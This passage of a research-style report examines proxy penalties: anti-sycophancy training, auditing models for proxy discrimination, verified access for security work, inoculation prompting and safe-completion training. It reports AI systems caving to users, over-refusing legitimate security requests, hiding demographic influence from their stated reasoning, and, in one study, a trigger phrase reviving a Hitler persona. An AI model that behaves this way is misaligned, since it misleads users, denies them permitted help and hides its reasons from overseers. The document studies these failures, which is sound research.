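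These prompts test the one-ability explanation imperfectly. Except for tool results, the model got the reliable source's view from the user's message, as in "A professor who teaches this subject says the answer is" followed by an option. One of the prompts instructs the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses, and those claims include the user's report of what a professor said.

A second experiment avoids this problem, because it involves neither instructions nor further training. Shapira and colleagues collected 512 cases in which a model had yielded to an unsupported user. For each of the model's weights, w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss on the yielding response, ℓ, and so make that response less likely:

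change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

They protected the weights most important for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring others, out of billions, to zero. After this change, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 48.6% of its right answers when a user pushed back, down from 84.7%. Scores on most general tests hardly changed. But the model responded less to reliable sources. When it had been wrong and a source gave the right answer, its average shift toward that answer fell from 6.14 to 2.86 in log-odds. None of the 512 cases had included such a source.

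The researchers then repeated the selection using only reliable sources and no user opinions, which picked 30% to 39% of the same weights. By comparison, repeating the original selection with new examples picked 70% to 85% of them, and a selection based on factual recall picked about 1%. Deference to users and learning from sources therefore share some, but not all, of their weights.

Ma and colleagues found overlap as well. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behavior on TruthfulQA were the same. The average changes in internal activity caused by pressure and by evidence also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

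The similarity in direction is weaker evidence than it looks. Both changes were measured against a conversation with no second message, so part of the similarity may come from receiving any second message. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, computed a related similarity of 0.785 between caving and self-correction, but withdrew the result after shuffling the labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9.

The pruning experiment shows that suppressing sycophancy can damage useful updating without any learned proxy. But in joint training, better data removed a loss of about 50 points on EX-FEVER, which is hard to explain if sycophancy and useful updating are inseparable. The damage probably comes from both a learned proxy and some overlap between the two.

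If models had learned to distrust users in particular, anti-pressure training should do more harm when the evidence appears as the user's opinion than when it appears as a reference note. This was true for Llama 3.1 on the math questions, where it lost 53 points with the user's opinion and 18 with the reference note. On EX-FEVER, the two losses were about equal.

### Giving the model room to reason

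In their behavioral tests, Shapira and colleagues asked models to return only the letter of an option, and Lee's experiments suggest that this restriction matters. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether or not the answer was correct, and limited how many tokens (words or parts of words) the models could write before their final answer.

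| Model | Token limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

Both models corrected far more of their mistakes when they had room to reason, while the rate at which they abandoned right answers changed much less. A challenge that contained no information therefore made them more accurate overall.

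Let a be the share of questions the model first answers correctly, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ak

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy when its starting accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3 4B with long replies, starting accuracy was 66%, below the threshold of about 76%, so challenges helped. A benchmark that counts only k would still score the longer replies as worse, because k rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

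Lee also tried to suppress caving by *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. When Qwen3 4B had to answer immediately, strong steering reduced how often it abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero. But steering also reduced how often the model corrected wrong answers, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy did not improve.

In a further test, Lee applied the steering only when a separate predictor judged the first answer to be right, and sometimes steered the other way when it did not. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B by no more than 0.4 points and that of Qwen3 8B by no more than 1.0. When Lee replaced the predictor with the true answer key, the gains were 6.9 and 1.5 points. Steering with the answer key corresponds to an aware rule, so the difference between the two results is accuracy lost by not knowing who is right. The predictors were fairly good, with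 an AUC of 0.81, but not good enough to aim the steering well.

### Separating opinions from evidence

A method can also improve both behaviors by identifying which parts of the input are opinion and which are evidence. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model first quotes the user pressure and the relevant information in a prompt. When it answers, a program reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information.

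The tests used prompts in which a supplied passage supported one answer and the user insisted on another. Qwen3.5 9B followed the passage in 58.2% of cases, up from 44.0%, and followed the user in 5.5%, down from 22.5%. Across five models, the method reduced deference to user pressure by an average of 18.8 points compared with the strongest alternative, and increased use of the passage by 5.5 points when the two conflicted.

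The conflicting passages were deliberately false, and the benchmark counted following them as correct. The results therefore show that the program can separate a user's opinion from other text, but not that it can tell good reasons from bad ones. He and colleagues also left out questions the model had first answered wrongly. The method treats a user's correct but unsupported hint as pressure, so it may suppress such hints along with mistakes.

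Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviors by removing the part that each steering direction shared with the other. The number of settings that improved the use of evidence without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The changes were small, and the test had only 120 questions. For Llama 3.1, the best setting gained 1.5 points on evidence presented as the user's opinion, which amounts to one question.

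### Overcorrection in deployed models

Evidence that companies have made their chatbots too resistant is more indirect. Opus 5 deferred less to users than Sonnet 5 did, and it also made much less use of reliable sources, which is suggestive. But Shapira and colleagues point out that models may differ in how strongly they hold their first answers. Opus 5 may simply be more confident, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training against sycophancy.

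The way a company measures sycophancy can push models toward stubbornness. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on people who ask Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, maintain positions when challenged, give praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These criteria favor maintaining a position, but the quoted description doesn't include giving it up when the user has a good point. Training a model to score well on them could therefore reward it for resisting justified objections.

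In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *GPT-5.3 Instant*, one user complains of a model that sounds friendly but needlessly argues against points the user has already qualified. For example, if the user says something is true "in certain cases", the model might reply that it does not apply to everyone. This is a single complaint, not a finding by OpenAI, and it does not establish what caused the behavior.

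A colder tone doesn't necessarily mean a model has been overcorrected. When the Oxford researchers trained some models to be less empathetic, their performance held steady or improved. Prompts against sycophancy can do more harm. With one of their prompts, Shapira and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to avoid being "overly agreeable" and to consider whether the user's claims were correct. This lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 62.4% to 37.2%, although the questions contained no user opinions.

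## How to detect that a model acts on a proxy

Many features reveal something about a person's sex or race, but a model may not use them, or may use them for a good reason. In the firm with 100 applicants, experience reveals a little about sex, but the firm would value it anyway. Hair length reveals more, and the firm's blind rule uses it only because of the hiring target. An auditor therefore has to check both whether a feature can reveal the hidden variable and whether the model uses the feature because it does.

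### Predicting the hidden variable from the inputs

An auditor can start by training a classifier to predict Z from the model's inputs. In the 100-applicant firm, hair length alone predicts sex with an AUC of 0.80, and adding experience raises the AUC to 0.83.

A model can act on a proxy even when the AUC for predicting the hidden variable is low. The admissions records predicted gender with an AUC of 0.59, and the fairness constraint still moved people according to how female their applications looked. AUC also averages over everyone, so it can be low even when one value of a feature strongly predicts group membership for a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a yes-or-no feature that was "yes" for 1% of people. At one setting, 92% of those people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population, but the AUC was 0.51. A flexible model could still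 use that value to treat those people differently.

Sharma's *distributional proxy test* therefore measures the most revealing part of a feature:

1. Divide the feature into regions. Each category can be a region, and a numerical feature can be split into, say, ten equal-sized bins.
2. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region.
3. Flag the feature if the largest share reaches the threshold T.

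The threshold is

T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence required. A B of 5 means that group members must be five times as likely as other people to fall in the region. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the overall odds of membership, π/(1 − π), by B. These are the thresholds for B = 5:

| Group's share of the population, π | Share needed in one region, T |
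|---|---|
| 3% | 13% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 83% |

A single cutoff for all groups would make proxies for small groups very hard to find. If a region had to be 95% one group, B would need to be 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

No regulator has set a value for B, and a lender that chooses its own can change how many of its features count as proxies. In the 100-applicant firm, 80% of long-haired applicants are women, which corresponds to a B of 4, so hair length would be flagged at B = 3 but not at B = 5. Sharma suggests calibrating B against features that lenders already consider acceptable, such as credit scores, which also differ between groups. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

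The size of the regions matters too. Small bins find small pockets of a group, but they also flag more features by chance.

The test examines one feature at a time, so it misses proxies that several features form together. Women in the firm are 1.5 times as likely as men to lack experience and 4 times as likely to have long hair, so both features would pass at a threshold of B = 5. But 24 women and only 4 men are inexperienced and have long hair, which gives the combination a B of 6.

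### Comparing decisions with and without the target

A developer can find out whether an outcome target made a model use a proxy by training one version with the target and one without, then comparing their decisions for the same people. Neither a classifier for Z nor the distributional proxy test examines the model's decisions.

Lipton and colleagues plotted this comparison for the admissions data, with each applicant's likelihood of being a woman, estimated from the other features, on one axis and their original chance of admission on the other. Markers show which applicants' admission decisions changed. If the target works through proxies, the gains cluster among applicants whose other features suggest they are women, and the losses among those whose features suggest they are men, whatever their actual gender. With separate cutoffs for men and women, every change would be a woman gaining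 a place or a man losing one.

This comparison can show that the target caused the change, which most other tests can't. But it misses any proxy the model already used, such as one inherited from biased managers. Some decisions may also change by chance when a model is retrained, so the developer should train several versions without the target to see how much they differ.

Outsiders can rarely train both versions. The audit of Meta's housing ads was an exception, because the auditors could turn the correction on by declaring that an ad was for housing.

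The developer can also check whether the target changed how people rank within each group. Goethals and colleagues argue for comparing rankings of scores rather than acceptances, because fairness methods often change how many people a model accepts. On census income data, the original model accepted 24.7% of people, while one fairness method accepted 0.5% and another accepted 39.3%. Counting who gained and lost acceptance would mix changes in the number accepted with changes in ranking.

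The rankings can show drastic changes. On data about US law students, one method reversed the order of about 94% of pairs of non-white students (Kendall's tau = −0.87).

Comparing scores can also miss reordering. One method that Goethals and colleagues tested leaves the scores, and so their ranking, unchanged but flips some decisions at random within each group. A person with a high score may then be rejected while someone in the same group with a low score is accepted, so the developer should also check the final decisions. Even a large change in order does not identify the feature that caused it.

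### Changing only the suspected proxy

In a *paired-input test*, the auditor takes many cases and gives the model two versions of each that differ only in the suspected proxy. In the 100-applicant firm, changing short hair to long hair raises an applicant's chance of being hired by 25 percentage points, whether or not the applicant has experience. The auditor only needs to be able to submit cases, so the test also works on commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

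In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used paired résumés to test language models as recruiters. They took real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. The models decided whom to interview, and every prompt included an instruction against bias.

With simple prompts, interview rates hardly differed by race or gender. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men. A paired test with simple prompts can therefore miss a bias that appears in actual use.

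Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the résumés and added membership in a college alumni group. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. Several open models favored the candidates from the historically Black colleges, so removing the names had not made the résumés anonymous.

A college can signal prestige and region as well as race, so this gap alone does not prove that the models responded to race. Paired tests show that a feature affects decisions, but not why. For example, changing an applicant's experience in the 100-applicant firm would alter the chance of being hired by 75 percentage points, but experience is a legitimate reason to hire someone. The tests also cover only the features that an auditor thinks to change.

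The models' explanations did not reveal the effect of the demographic signal. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only that signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An auditor who read the reasoning without comparing the paired résumés would have found nothing wrong.

The suggested test for refusal triggers, which adds a phrase such as "can you help me" to a request, is also a paired test.

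### Adding the hidden variable back

If a feature matters only because it stands in for Z, a model that has Z as an input should give that feature no weight. In the 100-applicant firm, a developer could retrain the model with the same target and with sex added as an input. The best rule would then give hair no weight but still favor experience. The developer could use the retrained model only for this test, not for hiring.

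Auditors of insurance prices use a related method, but they leave the pricing model unchanged. They fit one regression that predicts the insurer's quotes from legitimate factors, and another that also includes race. If the weight on a factor changes when race is added, the factor was carrying information about race.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied this test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. With the usual statistical formula, it flagged none of them. That formula treats the two regressions as independent, but both are fitted to the same quotes, so their errors tend to move together. Ignoring this overstates the uncertainty about the change in weight:

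variance of the change = variance of weight 1 + variance of weight 2 − 2 × their covariance

With the covariance included, the change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers and large enough to flag 16 of them. Huang and Hooker present this as an illustration of the method rather than a conclusion about any insurer, because the data describe zip codes instead of individual customers and race was only estimated.

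The regression test would miss the proxy in the 100-applicant firm. Long hair adds exactly 25 points to an applicant's chance of being hired, and experience adds exactly 75. Those two features fully explain the rule's output, so adding sex to the regression changes neither weight. Retraining with sex as an input would reveal that hair counts only because of the target.

### Association and influence

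Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, give a definition that combines what a feature reveals with what it does. A model has *proxy use* of Z if some intermediate result in its calculation meets two conditions:

- *Association*: the result and Z each help to predict the other. The measure is 0 when they are independent and 1 when each determines the other.
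- *Influence*: the result affects the decision. The measure is the probability that the decision changes when this result is replaced with that of a randomly chosen person and everything else stays the same.

With X as the intermediate result and H as entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the association is

1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)]/H(X, Z)

In the 100-applicant firm, with the lottery draws held fixed, the two features score as follows:

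| Feature | Association with sex | Influence on hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Hair length | 0.16 | 12.5% |
| Experience | 0.01 | 37.5% |

Experience has three times the influence, but its association with sex is so weak that a sensible threshold would exclude it. The auditor has to choose the thresholds for both influence and association.

Because the definition applies to intermediate results, it can distinguish different uses of the same input. A bank might sort zip codes into two sets, each with some mostly white and some mostly Black areas. The zip codes could reveal race, but the bank's sorting does not, so there is no proxy use. Another bank might favor mostly white zip codes and hide this by also offering loans to people elsewhere who have shown little interest in borrowing. It can then offer loans to Black and white people at equal rates, which would satisfy demographic parity, while still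 sorting them by a proxy for race.

Datta and colleagues built a program that searches a model for such results. They tried it on a decision tree trained to predict income from census records with gender removed. The tree's first split used relationship status, which often reveals gender because its values include "husband" and "wife". Sharma's test flags the same two values, but only searching the tree shows that the model relied on them.

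Proxy use can still be acceptable. A model trained on Japanese credit records without gender first split applicants by whether they were unemployed, which was weakly associated with gender. Datta and colleagues note that a lender could defend this split as relevant to repayment, and they leave that judgment to people.

The program needs access to the model's inner workings, and the researchers built it for simple models such as decision trees and weighted scores. It can miss many weak proxies that add up to a strong one. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) applies the same definition to retailers that infer pregnancy from shopping histories, and assumes that the audited company isn't trying to evade the search. A company could hide a proxy by rewriting its model so that no single step contained it.

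### Comparing the reasons for decisions

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) compares how much each feature contributes to the predictions for different groups. It measures these contributions with *Shapley values*. A feature's Shapley value is its share of the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. For a rule that adds up weighted features, a common version of this value is the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value for that feature and the average value.

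The average chance of being hired in the 100-applicant firm is 50%. Long hair adds 12.5 points to it and short hair subtracts 12.5, while having or lacking experience adds or subtracts 37.5. These are the average contributions for each sex:

| Group | From hair | From experience | Average chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +7.5 points | −7.5 points | 50% |
| Men | −7.5 points | +7.5 points | 50% |

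The hiring rates are equal because the contributions cancel out. To detect differences between groups in these contributions, Mougan and colleagues train a second model to predict the group from the contributions alone. If the contributions have the same distribution in every group, the second model's AUC is 0.5. In this firm, it could reach 0.83. The auditor can then examine which contributions the second model used. Here, it would mainly use those from hair.

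Features that reveal the group but don't affect the predictions don't change the method's result, because their contributions are zero. The method also needs no record of who turned out to be a good employee or borrower, so Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes it for checking a model's predictions before anyone acts on them.

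However, an AUC above 0.5 does not prove that a model uses a proxy. If the firm hired on experience alone, the second model could still reach 0.60, because more of the men have experience. Mougan and colleagues prove that equal distributions of contributions guarantee demographic parity, so every model that fails parity also fails their test, even if it relies only on legitimate factors.

Explanations of single decisions can also hide a proxy made up of several features. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* considers a credit applicant, Yahya, whose good rating has an explanation that never mentions gender but, among real people, applies only to men. The paper counts an explanation as a factor in proxy discrimination when everyone it fits shares the same protected trait. Finding such cases requires knowing which combinations of features occur in reality.

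### Looking inside a language model

A language model can pick up information about a person from a whole page of text, rather than from columns labeled "college" or "hair length". Researchers look for this information in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. In *probing*, they train a small classifier to predict Z from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about Z.

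A probe's success does not prove that the model uses the information. A probe can usually predict gender from a résumé with a first name on it, even if changing the name would never change the model's decision. Karvonen and Marks tested models with the same names in simple and realistic prompts, and with the simple prompts, interview rates hardly varied with the name.

Removing the information gives better evidence of use. Karvonen and Marks took short artificial prompts that signaled a person's race or gender and averaged a model's activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a *direction*, u, along which the activations vary with the trait. While the model read real résumés, the researchers replaced each activation v with

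v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages were 2 and 6, every activation would move to 4 along the direction and otherwise stay the same.

In four open models, this reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 points in every setting. It also reduced the gaps between colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction for race using separate prompts without such college signals. This suggests the models used the college partly as evidence of race, not only as a sign of prestige or region.

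Removal can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the trait. When Karvonen and Marks set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, Gemma 3 models stopped giving valid answers. With the midpoint, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma 3 models and by less than half a point in the other two. Researchers can check for such damage by removing a random direction of the same size. If that changes the decisions as much, the original result is weak evidence that race affected them.

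A model may still act on a proxy even if removing the direction that represents it doesn't change the model's behavior. The model may also store the same information in another form that a single direction doesn't capture.

These experiments show that language models acted on information about race and gender, but they don't show that an outcome target caused this. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the gaps favored Black and female candidates because of diversity language in the company's description, but the gaps remained about as large after that language was deleted. Training against discrimination could have caused the gaps. Testing that would require comparing the same model before and after the training.

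### Why auditors need data on the hidden variable

An auditor usually needs a record of Z to detect that a model acts on a proxy, even though the model can do so without one. Without knowing which applicants are women, the auditor cannot measure how well hair predicts sex, check how the model ranks women relative to each other, or compare the contributions of features between groups. Paired tests don't require these records, but the auditor still has to know what the changed feature signals, for instance that most students at Morehouse are Black.

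Lenders and insurers often have to estimate race, which can hide a proxy. Suppose the estimates give every member of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else 10%. A region in which the group's true share is 95% will then appear to have a share of

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

If the threshold is 95%, the test misses the proxy. Sharma recommends lowering the threshold to match the accuracy of the race estimates, which requires a sample of people whose race is known. This correction fails when the estimates are based on the suspected proxy. For example, an auditor who estimates race from zip codes cannot use those estimates to measure how well zip codes predict race.

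When researchers test for sycophancy, they can supply Z, which is whether the user is right. The tests of warranted updating used questions with known answers, so the researchers had this information even though the model did not.

Intent is much harder to record, and the people who label refusal benchmarks mostly judge it from the text. If an auditor uses those labels to measure how well alarming words reveal intent, the words will look more informative than they are, because the labelers relied on the same words.

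## Designs that avoid penalizing proxies

A proxy penalty arises when a target depends on a hidden variable, the rule can't use that variable, and other features partly reveal it. Designers can change these conditions by giving the rule the variable, using it in training and then canceling its effect, choosing a target that doesn't depend on it, or limiting how the rule responds to other features. Some of these designs remove the penalty but leave outcomes unequal, and giving the rule the variable, the most direct option, is often illegal.

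### Separate cutoffs for each group

An employer allowed to use applicants' sex can meet a hiring target by setting separate cutoffs for women and men. Lipton and colleagues' proof covers targets for acceptance rates, but separate cutoffs work for many other targets. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) cites a result by Celis and coauthors that covers equal error rates and equal accuracy among the people a model accepts.

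Jiang and Dobriban's method starts from a finished model. For each group, it works out which combinations of correct and mistaken acceptances different cutoffs can produce. It then picks the combinations that lose the least accuracy while keeping the groups within a chosen distance of each other. On criminal defendant data and income data, the method roughly met three fairness requirements at once, while changing few of the original decisions and losing almost as little accuracy as possible.

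To meet a target exactly, the method may choose at random between two cutoffs for the same group. A candidate whose score lies between them can then lose to a slightly weaker candidate, but the loss depends on chance rather than on a proxy.

The decision-maker has to know each person's group and be allowed to use it. US law generally forbids this for sex and race in hiring and for race in college admissions. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, note that using sensitive attributes for prediction is accepted in medicine, and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders use age in credit scoring. Budget splitting applies the same idea to ads, but Meta's settlement barred housing advertisers from targeting people by protected traits.

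### Verified access for security researchers

A chatbot can't observe a user's intent, but a company can check who the user is. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may want either to fix the flaws or to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered people working in good faith, and in February 2026 it began a pilot that gives verified users fewer restrictions.

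OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that its trusted access program would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who provided more evidence that they were defenders could apply for higher tiers. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI had added Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, along with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to approved users.

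Starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Anthropic says organizations that use the developer API or the Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while independent researchers and users on other paid plans qualify only for "Defense Access". Applicants must supply identifying details, describe their security work and attest to the security controls their tier requires.

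Anthropic still blocks work with little defensive use, such as writing ransomware, even for verified users, according to Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's program. Verified users can get access to work that serves both attack and defense, such as exploiting a vulnerability to confirm that it is real. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes having a request blocked and then getting approval for such work a few days after registering.

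These programs verify a person's identity and occupation, which are better evidence of intent than the wording of a request but are still proxies for it. A security professional can misuse a model, and a well-meaning student may have no credentials. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help exploiting a known flaw:

| Users | Defenders | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 950 | 50 | 5% |
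| Verified | 600 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Unverified | 350 | 48 | 12% |

The formula from the bleach example gives the highest share of attackers at which answering is still worthwhile. If the company puts that cutoff at 1%, it has to refuse everybody when it can't verify users, so verification lets it help 600 defenders. If the cutoff is 9%, the company would answer everybody without verification. Once it verifies users, it should refuse the unverified ones. This stops 48 attackers, but it imposes a proxy penalty on people without credentials, and 350 defenders lose help they used to get.

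The checks also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic has required participants to let it retain their data. OpenAI may limit its more permissive models for customers whose data it does not keep, because it can see less about who is using the model and why. Retained data could help a company notice when a verified user's requests become harmful, which an identity check alone can't do.

### Averaging out the hidden variable

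When a decision-maker may use Z in training but not in decisions, it can train an aware model and then remove the effect of Z. Pope and Sydnor proposed this in 2011 for statistical profiling, and Lindholm and coauthors later developed it for insurance pricing.

Let m(x, z) be the aware model's prediction for a person with visible features x and group z. An ordinary blind model in effect predicts

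Σ P(Z = z | x) × m(x, z)

where the sum runs over the groups. It weights each group by the probability that a person with these features belongs to it, so a feature can change the prediction just by suggesting a group. The averaged model instead predicts

Σ P(Z = z) × m(x, z)

This design weights the groups by their shares of the whole population, so the weights are the same for everybody. A feature matters only if it helps predict the outcome among people of the same group.

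Suppose the 100-applicant firm's managers used to hire 90% of experienced men, 50% of experienced women and nobody without experience. An ordinary blind model trained on their decisions scores experienced applicants at 84% if they have short hair and 61% if they have long hair, because most of those with long hair are women. The aware model learns that hair makes no difference within either sex. Averaging its predictions for men and women gives every experienced applicant 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, whatever their hair length.

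But the firm still hires the 50 experienced applicants, 20 women and 30 men, so the hiring rates stay at 40% and 60%. Averaging removes the proxy, but the gap remains because it comes from experience.

The firm can't solve this by averaging a rule that already meets the target. The best aware rule hires every experienced woman, one in six inexperienced women, five in six experienced men and no inexperienced men. Averaged over the sexes, it gives an experienced applicant a 92% chance and an inexperienced one an 8% chance. These are the average results:

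| Rule | Women hired | Men hired | Experienced hires | Effect of long hair on chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware, with the target | 25 | 25 | 45 | None |
| Best blind rule, with the target | 25 | 25 | 43 | +25 points |
| Averaged, from managers' decisions | 20 | 30 | 50 | None |
| Averaged, from the aware rule | 20.8 | 29.2 | 45.8 | None |

The last rule results in about four fewer experienced hires and less than one additional woman hired. Any rule that ignores hair and treats women and men with the same experience alike can narrow the gap only by giving experience less weight.

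### Setting everyone to the same group

A close relative of averaging enters one fixed group for everybody. Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, proposes training a loan model with race as an input and then scoring every applicant as if they were white. A loan is approved when

P(default | race = white, x) < t

where t is the highest risk the lender accepts. Lam's aim is to let lenders use information such as zip codes and education, which may help predict repayment but also reveal race. Including race in training separates what a zip code reveals about repayment from what it reveals about race. Lam reports that the method improved accuracy across racial groups on a public survey of US mortgages.

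The choice of default matters when a feature has different meanings in different groups. In the hypothetical bank described earlier, a trait signals a good borrower in one group and a bad borrower in the other. If the bank scores everybody as a member of the first group, it will lend to the bad borrowers in the second group and reject the good ones. Averaging across the groups avoids favoring one group's pattern but loses much of the information.

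Both methods also need people from every group at each value of a feature. In Lam's example, so few white students attend historically Black colleges that a model can't separate the effect of the college from the effect of race. Lam recommends removing or replacing those values. Lenders should also exclude features with no causal link to creditworthiness, such as Lam's example of hair length.

Lam argues that scoring everybody as the same race should satisfy the ban on disparate treatment. However, Sharma notes that nobody has definitively established whether the law allows developers to use demographic data in this way, even if the finished model never receives it.

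### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting*, a method for training language models, resembles averaging. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that requests an unwanted behavior present in the training answers, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already explains the behavior, the model is meant to learn to behave that way only on request.

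Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* with a proxy they created on purpose. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. Some training prompts stated that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. The best of these prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Prompts that named an unrelated category, such as shoe size, did much worse.

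In another experiment, a small model, Gemma 2B, was trained on math problems in which the user always proposed a correct answer and the assistant praised it. The model learned to agree with wrong answers as well. Adding the inoculation instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, so success can depend on small differences in wording.

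To choose a prompt, Wichers and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behavior before training. In four settings, this measurement had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90 with how well the prompt worked. Developers still need to know the unwanted behavior in advance. The study did not test whether the math model could still accept a user's justified correction, so its results don't show that inoculation avoids the trade-off found in anti-pressure training.

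Inoculation differs from averaging once the model is in use. Applicants cannot change an averaged hiring model's weights for women and men, but an inoculated model still responds to instructions, and some of them may bring the unwanted behavior back.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with GPT-4.1. They trained it on a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with thousands of ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same answer format as the training data. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of tests with no instruction, but including the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected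 characters often triggered the Hitler persona.

A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar wording brought the behavior back. Training a model on its own responses also helped in a separate experiment, in which GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. With the training instruction present, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, and suggest that this kind of training probably carries less risk than their main experiments.

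### Judging the answer instead of the user

In refusal training, a model must refuse people who intend harm, although it can't observe their intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this target with one that depends on the model's own answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, called *safe completion*.

OpenAI's o3 was trained to decide whether to refuse by judging the request. It was given two questions about igniting a material used in fireworks. Both called for the same technical details, but one sounded more like a request for help with a weapon. o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the other, so an attacker could have got the information by rewording the question.

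Safe-completion training scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, on scales from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it does not help. Suppose a user asks the alarming question about bleach and the scores are as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for making the gas | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
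| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Which products to keep apart, and what to do after exposure | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The best answer is the same for a parent who has smelled fumes and for someone who wants to hurt somebody, so the model doesn't have to guess which one is asking.

To compare this with refusal training, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the safety method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, although those models differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers rated answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policy:

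| Models compared | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

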